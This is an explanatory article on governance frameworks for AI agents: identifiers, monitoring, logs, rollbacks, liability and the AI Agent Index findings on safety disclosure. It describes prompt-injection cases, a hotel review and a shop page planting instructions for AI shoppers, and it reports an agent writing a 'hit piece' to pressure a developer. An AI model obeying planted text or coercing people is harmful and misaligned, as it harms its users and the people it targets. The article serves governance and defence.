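# Governance frameworks for AI agents and the part computer scientists play in drafting them

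## AI agents and the ways they can be governed

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues a goal by using software tools, with limited human involvement. These tools may let it search the web, run code, send messages, fill in forms or spend money. The governance of AI agents consists of the laws, standards, technical specifications and company policies that determine what agents may do, how others can recognise and stop them, and who is responsible for the harm they cause. The field is young. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 widely used agents, 24 of which were released or gained major new abilities to act in 2024 and 2025. Governments, standards bodies, companies and universities have since published many rules and proposals, and computer scientists wrote or advised on a good number of them.

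### What separates an agent from a chatbot

Definitions of AI agents vary. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describe them as systems that can make decisions and act with limited human supervision to achieve complex goals. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) is more specific about how they work. An agent receives a task in ordinary language, and as the task runs, a language model determines which actions to take, in what order and how many. A conventional program instead follows steps that a programmer fixed beforehand.

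Suppose a traveller asks an assistant for a flight to Miami next weekend and a room in the hotel from their last trip, all for under $700. A chatbot replies with some flights and prices, and perhaps a link, but the traveller still has to log in, choose and pay. An agent logs in to the traveller's airline account, compares fares, pays with a stored card and emails the itinerary to the family. After each step, the software returns the result to the language model, whose output determines the next step, so if a flight is sold out, the agent searches again.

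A search tool sometimes works better than an AI agent. Afar's *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents* (November 2026) describes a test in which the writer asked Google's Gemini agent for a nonstop flight from Washington to Cancún. The agent clicked through Google Flights for 21 minutes and found a $767 ticket, then stopped once for the passenger's details and again for permission to buy. Google's AI Mode, a search tool that only answers questions, found a fare $138 lower in under ten seconds but left the booking to the writer.

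A chatbot usually causes harm only when a person acts on what it wrote. Staufer and colleagues point out that an agent can cause harm directly, for example by hacking a website. The difference is one of degree, since many chat products now come with tools. For their index, Staufer and colleagues included only systems that could reliably make at least three tool calls on their own and could change things on a computer as well as read them. Booth and colleagues exclude language models that work from their training data alone and those that only look up documents before answering.

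### Four difficulties in one booking

An airline may be unable to tell who made a booking. People often give an agent their own password, so the airline's records show only that the traveller's account bought a ticket. In NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post of August 2026, two of the agency's specialists warn that shared passwords leave gaps in accountability and that companies serving consumers may struggle to tell an agent from a human. Most of the agents in the 2025 index do not disclose by default that they are AI. This makes it harder to enforce rules like the policy United announced in November 2026, reported in CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*. Because an agent using a customer's password looks much like the customer to a website, United has to find other signs that an agent is making the booking.

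Even an airline that knows an agent is at work may not know what the traveller allowed. The traveller set a limit of $700, but the password carries no such limit and opens the whole account, including the frequent-flyer miles. In 2025, Mondaq's *The Next AI Frontier* explained that US law typically caps a cardholder's liability for an unauthorised credit card payment at $50, and that the card issuer can pass the loss to the merchant unless the merchant proves that the cardholder authorised the payment. It added that merchants lacked an accepted form of proof for payments that an agent starts. A year later, Mastercard and three partners tested one solution in a live booking, described in The Paypers' *Travelport, Mastercard complete live agentic flight booking*. The customer approved one flight at one price, and the payment could go ahead only if it matched that approval. A traveller cannot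 give an agent some kinds of authority at all. According to Engadget's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights*, United holds that only a human can confirm at check-in that a bag contains no explosives.

Speed makes both problems worse, because a fast agent can search, pay and send the email before the traveller has looked at the screen. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* reports that experts expect agents' autonomy to make it harder for people to step in before a failure does damage. Approving every step would restore control but remove most of the reason for using an agent, as the 21-minute search suggests. NIST's specialists add that people who see too many requests learn to click "allow" without thinking. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) instead recommends human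 decisions at points chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. For the Miami trip, that could mean letting the agent search freely but making it pause before any non-refundable purchase.

Choosing those points is hard because the significance of a step depends on what came before it. Reading the traveller's passport number and sending an email are both normal parts of booking, but sending an email to a stranger just after reading the passport number may be a leak. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* therefore proposes judging the whole path of steps.

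When a booking made by an AI agent goes wrong, at least four parties may share the blame: the developer that built the agent, the company that deployed it as a travel assistant, the traveller who gave the instruction, and the airline whose site it used. Blame is easiest to assign when an airline runs its own assistant. TechHQ's *Oh, Air Canada! Airline pays out after AI accident* (2024) recounts how Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffat, that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and Air Canada had to pay.

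That chatbot only gave wrong information, but Delta's newer assistant can change tickets. In August 2026 a passenger, Colleen McCarthy, asked it to cancel her outbound flight and keep the return. According to View from the Wing's *Delta's AI Told A Passenger Her Flight Home Was Safe*, the assistant confirmed this, but the refund record she posted listed both flights. She said Delta's staff then wanted almost twice as much for a new one-way ticket.

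Liability is harder still to assign for an independent assistant, since the airline did not choose the software and the traveller did not build it. Kolt (2025), in *Challenges in Governing AI Agents*, treats the division of liability among users, developers and intermediaries as an open question. Older law offers only a partial model, because a human travel agent works for a client, whereas *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) observes that an AI agent adds a third party, its developer. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports two solutions that the scholars Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh describe. One ties each agent to a legally responsible human. The other gives the agent legal personhood and assets to pay for the damage it does, while Air Canada's argument would have given its chatbot personhood without assets.

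### Five security terms

Security engineers dealt with parts of this problem long before AI agents existed, and later sections use their terms. Authentication is checking who or what is making a request, as when the airline's site checks a password. Authorisation is deciding what an authenticated party may do, such as viewing a booking or spending miles. Delegation is passing some of one's permissions to an agent, or from one agent to another. OAuth, a widely used standard, supports delegation by issuing a token, a digital pass that can carry narrower permissions than the traveller's password.

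Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires, which here is permission to search fares and make purchases up to $700 before the weekend. This is much harder to apply to open-ended work, and Booth and colleagues ask how to set such limits when an agent's actions are not fully predictable at deployment. In a prompt injection, someone plants text in material an agent reads, and the agent treats it as an instruction. For example, a hotel review could contain a line telling AI assistants to forward the traveller's inbox to a stranger.

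Least privilege limits the damage from prompt injection, since an assistant without access to the inbox cannot forward emails from it. It helps less with ordinary mistakes. One reader objected in a comment on NIST's post that permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does there. The Delta case fits this objection, since the assistant had permission to cancel flights and the passenger lost the one she wanted to keep.

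### Four dimensions of agency

How much control an agent needs depends on what kind of agent it is. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) compared seven definitions of agents from computer science and identified four properties, each of which they grade from 0 to 5. They then scored several systems, including a self-driving Waymo car and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic language model that was given tools such as browser control.

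| Dimension | What it measures | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | Waymo car | What it helps regulators decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | How far the system can act without outside direction | 3 | 4 | How closely people must watch it |
| Efficacy | How much it can change its surroundings, and how much those surroundings matter | 3 | 4 | Which safety measures it needs |
| Goal complexity | How well it can split a goal into subgoals and balance them | 4 | 4 | How to check that it does what people want |
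| Generality | How wide a range of tasks it can handle | 3 | 2 | Whether rules for one sector are enough |

The car scores higher on autonomy and efficacy because it drives without human control on real roads, where nobody can undo a collision, while the language model handles more kinds of task. A road-safety regulator could write most of the rules for the car, but no single regulator covers a system that both books flights and edits spreadsheets.

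The efficacy score combines a system's power to change its environment with the type of environment it acts in. A system that can only observe gets 0. Any other system in effect gets 1 to 3 points for its power, plus 0 if the environment is simulated, 1 if it is "mediated", meaning the system affects the world only through people, or 2 if it is physical. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present this as a rough guide, and the travel assistant is a case it doesn't clearly cover. When the assistant pays for a ticket, it acts without going through a person, but it touches nothing physical. The three categories have no obvious place for software that acts directly on other software, which is what most current agents do.

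Profiles also change. ChatGPT-3.5, which could only chat, scores 2 on both autonomy and efficacy. Giving a model a browser and a payment card raises its efficacy without changing the model, so a single assessment at release would miss the increase. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel see a case for reassessing each deployment regularly. Their scores describe systems from 2025 or earlier, and current agents would probably score higher on autonomy.

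### The instruments and their force

Six kinds of instrument recur in the governance of agents, and they differ mainly in what happens to someone who ignores them.

| Instrument | Who writes it | Force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | A legislature | Binding, with penalties or lawsuits behind it | The EU's AI Act |
| Regulator's guidance | A regulator or government department | Usually not binding alone, but it shows what officials expect | New South Wales' guide to AI agents in government |
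| Technical standard | A recognised standards body | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it | ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI within an organisation |
| Protocol | Companies, foundations or working groups | None in law, but programs that ignore it cannot connect with programs that use it | The Model Context Protocol, which links AI models to outside tools |
| Voluntary framework | Often a government agency | None, unless an organisation adopts it | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework |
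| Company commitment | One company or several together | Mostly reputation | The Frontier AI Safety Commitments |

An organisation may face most of these at once. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), written for small and medium-sized companies, cites the AI Act, NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001. Its minimum list for a company that uses agents includes a register of them, a named owner, a permission model, an audit trail and a kill switch. A voluntary standard can also become binding if a customer writes it into a supplier's contract or a legislature requires it for a whole industry.

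The more binding a document is, the more its wording matters. The New South Wales guide defines an agent as software that, among other things, "adapts continuously through learning". *Mind The Gap* (2026) criticises the guide for attributing human traits to software with verbs like "reason" and "decide". That objection is mostly about vocabulary, since Staufer and colleagues use similar words and state that they are shorthand. The learning clause has more practical consequences because, read literally, it would exclude a travel assistant that handles its hundredth booking exactly as it handled its first.

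Companies can also set rules for agents through their terms of service, without waiting for a legislature. United did so in November 2026, and The Indian Express' *United Airlines moves to block AI agents from its platform* notes that Amazon had blocked Muse, an agent from Meta, while Walmart had partnered with it. The same agent may therefore work with one retailer and not another. Few people are affected yet. Engadget reports that Uber handled 320 million trips and deliveries in the week of Halloween 2026, and that agents accounted for 500 food orders and four rides.

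### How computer scientists take part

Computer scientists can take part in this process in several ways, most of which require no government post. They can propose mechanisms, and Kolt lists several that computer scientists have proposed: identifiers for agents, automatic monitoring, shutdown controls and ways to reverse an agent's actions. They can measure what companies do. Staufer and colleagues recorded 45 items of information on each agent in their index, and found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries on safety. They can also write code, which matters most for protocols, because a protocol takes effect through the software that implements it. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* lists support for open-source protocol development as one of the programme's three priorities.

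Commenting is the most open way to take part in drafting. NIST's concept paper on agent identity invited emailed responses from anyone between 5 February and 2 April 2026. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that more than 600 arrived. The OpenID Foundation (2026), an organisation whose members work on digital identity, answered a related NIST request. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, now takes feedback continuously on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which has been the US government's official term for AI since an executive order of September 2026 and does not imply greater capability.

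Some technical people draft governance documents themselves, while others work as auditors. Three NIST specialists and Tom Clancy of MITRE drew on those comments to write the ten design principles that NIST published in October 2026. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes voluntary practices that US agencies issued that same month, after AI agents had broken into outside systems. The practices include using independent external auditors. There is plenty of room for such work, since fewer than 10 percent of developers in the first AI Agent Index, which Kolt co-led, reported an external safety evaluation.

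## Researchers' proposals for identifying and tracking agents

Technical researchers wrote some of the first plans for governing modern AI agents, when agents could still do little. In December 2023 OpenAI published *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, in which Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues proposed seven practices for the companies that build and deploy agents and for the people who use them. According to OpenAI, Yonadav Shavit, one of the paper's three lead authors, had earned a doctorate in computer science and then moved from AI research to full-time policy work.

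Shavit and colleagues open their paper with an example in which a user outside Japan asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent instead buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The developer, deployer, user and airline could each have prevented the mistake, so each can blame the others. Shavit and colleagues wanted everyone to agree on basic practices in advance, so that after an accident it would be clear who had not followed them. They also wanted at least one person or company to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm.

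| Practice | What it involves | A difficulty that Shavit and colleagues raise |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate suitability | The deployer or user tests whether the agent can do the task reliably | Rare errors add up over a long series of actions |
| Limit actions and require approval | The deployer bars some actions and makes the agent pause before others | An agent could persuade a person by email to take the barred action |
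| Set default behaviour | The developer builds in assumptions, for example that users don't want their money spent | An agent that keeps asking about preferences is tiresome and collects private details |
| Make activity legible | The user can see the agent's actions and written reasoning | The written reasoning may not be how the model reached its decision |
| Monitor automatically | A second AI system checks the first | One piece of planted text may hijack both |
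| Make actions attributable | An identifier links the agent to its user | Criminals have strong reasons to forge identifiers |
| Keep the agent interruptible | The user can always stop the agent and any agents it has started | Stopping halfway can leave a mess, such as a meeting with two of five invitations sent |

Shavit and colleagues warned that these practices were not enough even for the AI systems of 2023, and that none of them protected an agent from attackers trying to hijack it. Alongside their paper, OpenAI announced grants of $10,000 to $100,000 for further research, in a programme that has since closed.

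Shavit and colleagues gave attributability only two paragraphs, but later researchers developed it at length. Shavit's group proposed giving each running agent a unique identifier, similar to a business registration, that leads to the person responsible for it. They suggested keeping identifiers optional in many situations, to limit surveillance, while letting a bank or shop demand one before a payment. They also noted that if a hacker used an agent to write an attack, the victim would never see the identifier, because the victim would never deal with the agent.

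### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

Alan Chan, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, led three papers that turned this idea into a design. Kolt, who holds posts in both law and computer science at the Hebrew University, co-wrote two of them. The first of the three, *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by Chan, Ezell and colleagues, defines visibility as information about who uses agents, where, how and why, and proposes three ways to get it.

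An agent identifier shows other parties that they are dealing with an agent, or which agent it is. It could be a watermark in an image or an extra line in a web request. Its designers have to decide which of the agent's outputs carry it and who can read it. They can also attach an "agent card" with details of the underlying model (such as test results and past incidents) and of the particular agent (such as its goal, tools and permissions). The card can name the people and companies behind the agent.

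In real-time monitoring, software checks an agent's actions as they happen and can block or pause them, as a bank does with a payment it suspects is fraudulent. This doesn't require the deployer to store any records. Monitoring works best for clear rules such as spending caps. Software that watches many agents at once can also find problems that don't show up in any single agent's actions. For example, if several shops' pricing agents start raising prices together, they may be colluding.

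Activity logs let investigators examine what an agent did after the fact. The deployer records how the agent used its tools, and a shop or bank records what the agent did there. Some harms appear late, so people may need to keep the logs long after the agent has stopped running. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that screens, interviews and hires staff. Its bias may become visible only when someone looks at hiring across many companies. More detailed logs are more useful, but they cost more and expose more about users, so the paper presents its measures as options that need more study and does not call for their immediate adoption.

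### What an identifier would contain and who would issue it

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes the identifier in detail. One analogy it uses is an aircraft's tail number, which belongs to a single plane and links to its maintenance and incident records. An ID for an AI system likewise combines a unique string of characters with facts about the system, called attributes.

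Each ID belongs to an "instance", which is roughly one chat session with one user. An ID for the whole model would be too coarse, because a model may run in many sessions at once and an attacker may hijack one of them while the others work normally. Programs also present tokens to online services, but each service issues its own, so nobody can use them to follow an agent from one service to the next.

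The deployer would issue the ID, because it can see when a user starts a session. Chan and colleagues suggest a code in two parts, one for the system and one for the instance. A reopened chat would keep its old ID, since its past incidents still matter. Asking the model to redo an answer would start a new branch, with a new ID linked to the old one. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which work only inside one organisation's systems, from global ones that work anywhere on the internet. A shop needs a global identifier, and it helps if the agent's home organisation can match that identifier to its own local record and confirm that the agent exists.

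The ID paper tentatively suggests attributes such as the system card (the developer's description of the system and its tests), a database of incidents involving the system, and the IDs of any agents that started the system or were started by it. The links between agents matter when someone splits up a harmful task. Suppose a user tells an agent to run a telephone scam, and it creates sub-agents at several AI companies to make the calls. If the telephone company records each caller's ID, the police can follow the links back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could trace internet addresses instead, so in this case the ID would mainly save time.

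Shops, users and other agents would receive the ID when they deal with the agent, and auditors and regulators could get it later from records. Not everyone would see everything in it. If an ID included the user's identity, for example, the deployer might show that part only to government authorities.

An ID could be worthless if an attacker changed it on its way to the shop, forged it in a reputable company's name, or copied it from another agent. Encrypted connections, which most online services already use, protect against changes on the way. To guard against forgery, the deployer can add a digital signature, a code that it makes with a secret key and anyone can check with the matching public key. Copying is harder to stop because the ID has to be tied to each particular output. Chan and colleagues point to C2PA, a standard for attaching verifiable information about origin to images and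 other content, as a possible method.

An ID that passes these checks can still contain false information. As of April 2024, for example, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating its system card. A shop also has to decide whether to trust the issuer, which the paper does not address.

### Infrastructure outside the agent

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) treats identifiers as one part of a larger plan for shared systems outside the agent. Most safety research instead tries to change how the agent itself behaves, for example through training. The paper compares that approach to driver training and the shared systems to traffic lights. It groups the systems by three functions: attributing actions, shaping interactions and responding to harm.

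| Function | Tool | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Identity binding | Links an agent or its actions to a person or company |
| Attribution | Certification | Lets someone vouch for facts about an agent, and withdraw the certificate later |
| Attribution | Agent IDs | Identify each instance and carry its certificates |
| Interaction | Agent channels | Separate agents' traffic from other traffic, so that a service can shut it off in an emergency |
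| Interaction | Oversight layers | Detect when someone should step in and let them do so |
| Interaction | Communication between agents | Gives agents shared message formats and addresses |
| Interaction | Commitment devices | Hold agents to agreements, for example by keeping a payment in escrow |
| Response | Incident reporting | Collects reports of harm, including reports from other agents |
| Response | Rollbacks | Cancel or undo what an agent did |

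Certification has a discouraging precedent in TRUSTe, a company that sold privacy seals to websites but often failed to carry out the checks it advertised. One study found that sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. Chan and colleagues suggest supervising the certifiers and making them publish how they work.

### Tracing and reversing an order

Suppose a shop and an AI company both use these tools. A customer asks the company's shopping agent to buy a coffee machine for up to $200. The company creates an ID for the session, signs it, and keeps a private record that links the ID to the customer's account. The agent finds a machine for $180 and sends the shop an order with the ID attached.

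The shop's software first checks that the signature matches the AI company's public key and that the ID belongs to this order. Then it reads the attributes, which name the AI company, link to the system's incident record and include a certificate stating that the agent may buy things without asking the customer each time. The attributes don't include the customer's name, but the shop still needs a delivery address. If a check fails, the shop can refuse the order or ask for a person to confirm it. The ID paper recommends that services slow down agents without IDs but still let them in.

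The order passes every check, but it is for twelve machines because a page the agent visited contained a prompt injection with instructions for AI shoppers to buy a dozen. The ID could not have revealed this, since it shows who sent the order and not what the customer wanted. An oversight layer at the AI company could have caught the mistake by comparing the $2,160 total with the customer's $200 limit.

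Two days later the customer complains. The shop finds the ID in its order record and sends it to the AI company, which looks up the session in its logs and finds the injection. If a sub-agent had placed the order, the link to its parent's ID would lead to the same session. An independent auditor certifies that planted text hijacked the agent. The shop had agreed beforehand to reverse orders in such cases, so it cancels the eight machines still in its warehouse and refunds the customer. The other four have already arrived, and someone has to pay to return them.

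Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their infrastructure does not settle who pays. They also worry that easy reversals would give users less reason to watch their agents and developers less reason to build good oversight. One remedy they suggest is insurance, in which users would pay a premium or part of each loss for the right to reverse an order.

### What companies have built

The identifiers now in use are simpler than the ones in these papers. The main system is Web Bot Auth, a protocol under development at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains many of the internet's technical standards. An operator signs its agent's web requests with a secret key and publishes the matching public key on its own domain, so that websites can check who sent them (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Web Bot Auth*). Cloudflare, a company that protects and delivers websites, recognises agents through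 two programmes, Verified bots and Signed agents, according to *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026). Staufer and colleagues found that only one of the 30 agents in the 2025 index, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests. Others have since started, including Meta's Muse, which began signing some of its requests around 12 October 2026. The bot-detection company DataDome noticed the change, and Rijo (2026) reported it in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*.

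These signatures identify the company that runs the agent, but not the session or the user. They also don't establish that the user authorised a particular action, as Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents* points out. *Proof-of-Agentness* adds that an ordinary script could use an authenticated agent identity, so a valid signature doesn't even prove that an AI model is involved. In the coffee machine example, the shop would learn which AI company sent the order and would have to rely on that company for the rest.

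Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes AI agents as intermediaries that hide users from websites. Cloudflare explains the consequences by analogy with a personal assistant called Ezra, who runs errands for four clients. A store can't prove which client approved a disputed purchase because it dealt only with Ezra. A bank that catches one client guessing passwords can only ban Ezra, which locks out the other three. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* retells the story.

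In November 2026 Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity, an identity company, proposed a remedy called Trusted Agent Delegation. It combines several levels of user identification with reputation records, so that not every user has to reveal their identity. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports that a "Hashed User ID", a scrambled code for each user, already lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent. This code is closer to what Chan and colleagues proposed, although it identifies a user rather than a session. The coalition behind the plan intends to take it to the IETF but has not named its members.

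Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has built something closer to instance IDs and activity logs for its own customers. A preview version gives separate identities to agents that share a role and records each one's actions in AWS's logs. The agents can also present these identities to outside services. In 2025, Google introduced the Agent2Agent protocol for messages between agents, with a number of large companies as partners. Staufer and colleagues found it in six of the 30 agents they studied, and all six were products for businesses.

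Rollbacks, which undo an agent's actions, depend more on older arrangements. In 2025, Chan and colleagues cited banks' ability to void fraudulent payments and a research prototype by Shishir Patil and colleagues that returns software to a saved state. Neither gives a shop an agreed way to reverse an agent's order.

### Objections

The most serious objection concerns privacy. If an agent runs someone's errands, information about the agent is in effect information about that person, and the deployer holds most of it in one place. Even if an ID contains no name, the times and details of the agent's actions may be enough to identify the user, and shops could compare the IDs they have seen, much as advertisers use cookies to follow people across websites. A thief could steal the deployer's list of which ID belongs to which account, or a government could demand it. Shavit and colleagues add that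 people may censor themselves if they know someone is monitoring their agent.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge these risks and propose limits. Deployers would collect more data only where the stakes are higher, and regulators would normally see statistics instead of individual records. An investigator who wanted to identify a user would have to show a compelling need. A trusted intermediary could hold users' names and release them when necessary, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. The ID paper proposes concentrating requirements on activities such as making large payments and contacting people.

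These limits restrict what outsiders can see much more than what the deployer knows, since the deployer runs the agent and can read all its inputs and outputs. Web Bot Auth avoids much of the problem because its signatures name only a company. Adding a code for each user brings the problem back, especially if every site receives the same code for the same person, because sites can then easily compare records. Giving each site a different code makes that harder.

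A related worry is central control. If banks and shops accept only agents from certified deployers, people may have to use those deployers, even ones that log too much or serve the user's language badly. Cloud companies could also check which of their customers run agents, but because a few companies dominate the market, they would be monitoring much of society. Chan and colleagues therefore propose starting with voluntary standards and free tools that let anyone add an identifier to an agent. The proposal is modelled on Let's Encrypt, a non-profit organisation that issues free security certificates to websites. They also suggest giving users who comply some protection from legal liability, instead of shutting out those who don't.

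Large companies have already started blocking agents. Maynard reports in *Des agents silencieux sont déjà présents sur votre site*, a post for the web security company Akamai, that Amazon removed Muse from its store on 20 September 2026, saying that the agent had not identified itself and seemed to store customers' login details. On 13 October JPMorgan blocked outside agents from customer accounts, and Citi, Schwab and Bank of America took similar steps that week. A free identifier would have addressed only part of Amazon's complaint, and it would not have gotten an agent into a bank that blocks all outside agents.

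Some agents carry no identifier, including those that criminals run on their own computers. Chan and colleagues argue that such agents still need telephone lines, payment systems and websites, whose owners can demand an ID. This works only if the owner can tell an agent from a person. *FP-Agent* (2026), a study of how to recognise browsing agents, notes that many use ordinary browser software and that not all identify themselves, which makes voluntary systems such as Web Bot Auth ineffective against those that don't. In the 2025 index, six of the 30 agents presented themselves as the Chrome browser and used home or local internet addresses. Chan and colleagues suggested CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, as a stopgap, but warned that AI might learn to pass them.

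Even large companies sign inconsistently. Maynard reports that OpenAI's Dots agent signs its requests when it runs in the cloud but not when it runs on the customer's own computer, and that OpenAI tells customers to switch to their computer if a website blocks the cloud version. According to Fingerprint's *How to detect Grok Bot AI agent traffic* (2026), xAI's Grok Bot signed its requests until about 9 October 2026 and then stopped. Fingerprint has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells software that detects unsigned bots, but a website that checks signatures can easily confirm whether Grok Bot's requests are signed.

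Finally, companies may have little reason to adopt these proposals. An ID is useful only if other parties recognise it, so the first company to issue one gains little. A dominant company may even prefer a system that doesn't recognise its rivals' IDs. Shops may resist rollbacks because they dislike uncertain sales. Oversight layers and rollbacks help with malfunctions even if few others adopt them. Chan and colleagues suggest this could be a reason for organisations with small budgets to start with these tools.

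Some researchers see an encouraging precedent in HTTPS, the secure version of the web's basic protocol, which became normal without a central enforcer after browsers began warning people about sites that lacked it. Websites could likewise offer faster access to agents with IDs. The system that directs traffic between internet networks is a less encouraging precedent. It doesn't check whether a network's routing information is true, and in 2008 a Pakistani provider that was trying to block YouTube at home accidentally took it down worldwide. A version with verifiable routing information exists, but networks have been slow to adopt it.

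Websites have more reason than agent companies to push for IDs, because they bear nearly all the costs that Cloudflare lists, including disputed purchases and shared subscriptions. Agent companies may also come under pressure, since 65 percent of the 2,026 American adults in a survey cited by Biometric Update said they would hold the company behind an agent responsible for fraud. So far the companies have responded in opposite ways. xAI stopped signing Grok Bot's requests, and days later Meta began signing some of Muse's, about three weeks after Amazon removed Muse.

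## The AI Agent Index and what developers disclose

Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, and Noam Kolt led the team that built the AI Agent Index to find out how much the companies behind AI agents had made public. The index is a free online database with an entry on each agent's design, uses and safety measures. Its two editions describe the agents available at the end of 2024 and at the end of 2025. Leon Staufer led the second edition while studying for a master's degree at Cambridge, with Casper and Kolt as senior authors.

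### The first edition

*The AI Agent Index* (2025), by Casper, Bailey and colleagues, covers 67 systems. The researchers collected candidates from web searches, research papers, benchmark leaderboards and existing lists of agents. They then used a decision tree to select systems that work towards a goal, plan over many steps, need no exact instructions and affect the world with little human involvement. They excluded language models on their own and systems with one narrow job, such as proposing code fixes. They also excluded anything with no more agency than ChatGPT-4o, which ruled out many customer-service bots. The last step of the tree allowed exceptions, which they made only for systems that leading companies had announced but not yet released, such as OpenAI's o3.

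Each system has an "agent card" with 33 fields, including its intended uses, underlying model, safety tests, and shutdown procedures. The team filled in the cards from public documents and wrote "None" or "Unknown" where they found nothing. They then asked the developers to comment on the drafts, and 36 percent replied. Anyone can suggest a correction through an online form.

Developers were fairly open about how their agents worked. Of the 67 agents in the index, 47 had public documentation and 33 had public code. Developers disclosed much less about safety. A public safety policy existed for 13 agents (19.4 percent), public information on internal safety evaluations for 5 (7.5 percent), and public information on external ones for 6 (9 percent). Companies built 49 of the agents (73.1 percent) and academic groups built the other 18 (26.9 percent). Developers in the United States built 45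 (67 percent), and Kolt puts China's share at 12 percent.

These percentages are shares of agents, so developers with several agents count more than once, Google DeepMind three times and OpenAI twice. The academic projects probably lower the safety figures, since a university lab has less reason than a company to write a formal safety policy. But even if all 13 policies belonged to companies, only 27 percent of their agents would have had one.

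### The second edition

For the second edition, Staufer and colleagues chose fewer agents and studied each in more depth. They asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for lists of important agents and checked the 95 resulting candidates by hand. Besides meeting the tests of agency, an agent had to be open to the public, work without programming and handle general tasks. It also had to be prominent, which meant having 10,000 searches, 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, or a developer that was worth at least $1 billion, belonged to an industry safety group or had signed certain safety commitments. Thirty agents passed: 12 chat assistants, 5 that mainly operate a browser or computer, and 13 platforms on which businesses build their own agents.

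Seven authors filled in 45 fields for each agent. Each took certain fields across all 30 agents, so that the same person judged the same question every time. A second person reviewed every entry, and the team discussed the 37 of 1,350 entries on which reviewers differed. They wrote "None found" when they found no public information and "None" only when they had confirmed that something did not exist. GPT-5.2 then searched for errors, and a person checked each of its suggestions. The team did not test any agents themselves. They sent the companies draft entries on 12 December 2025 and gave them until 11 January to reply. About 23 percent responded, but only four of the 30 entries received substantive comments.

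Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 entries, and more than half of these gaps were in the eight fields on safety. These cover guardrails, sandboxing (running an agent in a closed environment), the risks tested, internal test results, outside testing, benchmark scores, rewards for people who report flaws, and known incidents. Public information was missing from 66 percent of the safety fields for business platforms, 60 percent for browser agents and 44 percent for chat assistants. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with public information in all eight fields, while Manus and Moonshot AI's agent had it in only one.

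Gaps in disclosure matter most for agents that run without supervision. Perplexity's Comet, an AI browser, doesn't stop for approval once a user gives it a task, and the team found no safety evaluation, third-party test or benchmark score for it. In 2025, security researchers found Comet vulnerable to prompt injection. Four other products that can act autonomously, from Alibaba, HubSpot, IBM and n8n, had no documented way to stop them.

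Many companies test the language model underneath an agent but publish nothing about the agent itself. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy came with any safety evaluation of the agent. In Free Malaysia Today's *Crucial safety info missing on AI 'agents'* (2026), Staufer argues that an agent's planning, tools and memory also produce behaviour that is critical to safety. He cites Scott Shambaugh, a software developer who reported that an agent had written a "hit piece" about him to make him accept its changes to an open-source project. Someone who claimed to own the agent said they had only given it general instructions to contribute to such projects. Testing the model in a chat window might never reveal this behaviour, because it depends on the agent having a blog and a rejected contribution.

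### Comparing the two editions

| | First edition (end of 2024) | Second edition (end of 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy or framework | 13 of 67 (19%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |
| Internal safety results | 5 of 67 (7.5%) | At most 5 of 30 (17%) |
| External safety testing | 6 of 67 (9%) | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| US developer | 45 of 67 (67%) | 21 of 30 (70%) |

The share of agents with a safety policy seems to have more than doubled in a year, but the new selection rules could explain most of the increase. They excluded academic prototypes and most small developers, and signing safety commitments was one way to qualify. The two editions also counted policies differently. Casper and colleagues looked for a formal safety policy, while Staufer and colleagues counted agents whose documents refer to a wider framework, such as Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard. The figures for the United States are similar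 in both editions but measure slightly different things, because the first used the lead author's university for academic projects and the second used the country where a company is incorporated.

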